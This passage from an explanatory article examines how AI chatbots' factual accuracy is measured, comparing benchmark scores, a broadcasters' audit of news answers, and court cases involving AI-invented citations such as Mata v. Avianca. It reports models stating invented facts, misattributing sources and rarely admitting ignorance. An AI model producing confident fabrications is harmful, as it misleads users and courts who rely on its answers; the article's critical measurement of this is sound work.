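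But OpenAI's models changed in the opposite direction. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra did significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on analysis and worse on presentation. Similarly, Claude Fable 5.1 led Claude Opus 5 by 45 points on analysis and trailed it by 77 on presentation. These comparisons show no general tendency for presentation to improve faster than analysis. They are also only indirect evidence about fluency and factual reliability, since presentation includes layout and a well-argued memo can still contain a false figure.

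### Different kinds of accuracy

Google's FACTS Leaderboard averages scores from four kinds of factual test. When it launched in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 68.8%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 62.1% and GPT-5 with 61.8%. Progress between the two Gemini models was uneven. The score on questions that call for a web search rose from 63.9% to 83.8%, while the score on questions about images fell slightly, from 46.9% to 46.1%.

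Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score on FACTS despite its 88% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. The FACTS average does not show how rarely the model admitted ignorance.

### Audits of chatbots with web search

Most people use chatbots that can search the web, and they ask about current events as well as obscure facts. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a large audit of how chatbots answer questions about the news. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers for factual errors, poor sourcing, missing context and failure to separate opinion from fact.

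The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with 31% of answers having serious ones, such as missing or misleading attributions. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Gemini did worst by far, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

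The 45% figure is therefore not an error rate, because an answer can be entirely true and still count as a failure if it credits the wrong news outlet. Correct attribution matters to readers who want to check the answer and to broadcasters, who have an interest in being credited for their work. The 20% figure is closer to what closed-book tests measure, but the two can't be compared directly, for several reasons.

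The audit counts whole answers, and a news answer usually makes many claims. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, each with a 2.2% chance of a major error, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one such error is

$$1 - 0.978^{10} \approx 0.20.$$

When each answer contains many claims, an audit could find major errors in a fifth of the answers even if almost 98% of the claims had none. Each AA-Omniscience question has a single fact as its answer, so one error makes one wrong answer.

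The questions differ as well. Artificial Analysis chooses difficult ones, while the broadcasters asked about subjects in the news, which are often widely reported but can change after a model's training ends. Search can supply the missing facts, but a chatbot may find an outdated article, mistake satire for reporting or cite a real page that does not support its claim. A closed-book test can't detect these errors.

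AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer, while the audit's percentages are shares of all the answers evaluated. A model with a hallucination rate of 50% and an accuracy of 65% therefore gives wrong answers to 17.5% of all questions. This figure is not comparable with the audit's 20%, although the two are close, because the questions, the standards for an error and the tools available to the model are all different.

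The audit also covers products that have since changed. The broadcasters collected the answers in the spring of 2025, before any of the models in the AA-Omniscience table came out. The results are good evidence that search did not make the chatbots of the time dependable sources of news, but they are little evidence of chatbots' error rates at the end of 2026, and a single audit cannot show a trend. A follow-up would measure the trend better with new questions selected in the same way than with the original questions, because old news is easier to find and summarize than recent news. Journalists should also regrade some of the old answers, in case their standards have changed.

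### Invented citations in court

Fluent errors that nobody checked have ended up in court filings. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since kept a public database of cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By the end of 2025 it contained several hundred cases from many countries, and in many of them people had represented themselves.

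The growth of such a list does not show that models are inventing more. The number of recorded cases is approximately

$$\text{cases} = N \times h \times u \times d,$$

where $N$ is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, $h$ is the share of these drafts that contain an invented citation, $u$ is the share of those that the filer fails to correct, and $d$ is the share of the uncorrected filings that a court notices and that somebody then records.

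Suppose people prepare 10,000 filings with AI in one year, and 4% of the drafts contain an invented citation. If filers correct half of these drafts and courts catch half of the rest, the list grows by 100 cases. The next year, people prepare 50,000 filings with AI, and only 2% of the drafts contain an invented citation. If filers and courts catch the same proportions as before, the list grows by 250. The number of new cases has more than doubled, although the models' error rate has halved.

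The list would also grow if judges and opposing lawyers were more vigilant, because that would raise $d$. More convincing invented citations could make the list longer or shorter. Filers would catch fewer of them, which would add cases, but courts might also miss more, and those would stay in the filings without being recorded.

The database is evidence that invented citations reach courts despite the penalties, but only a study that samples filings and checks every citation in them could estimate how common they are. Tests of legal work have started to check for the same problem. Harvey LAB-AA, described on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, gives AI agents 120 legal tasks and compares their work with the source documents. The current version gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.
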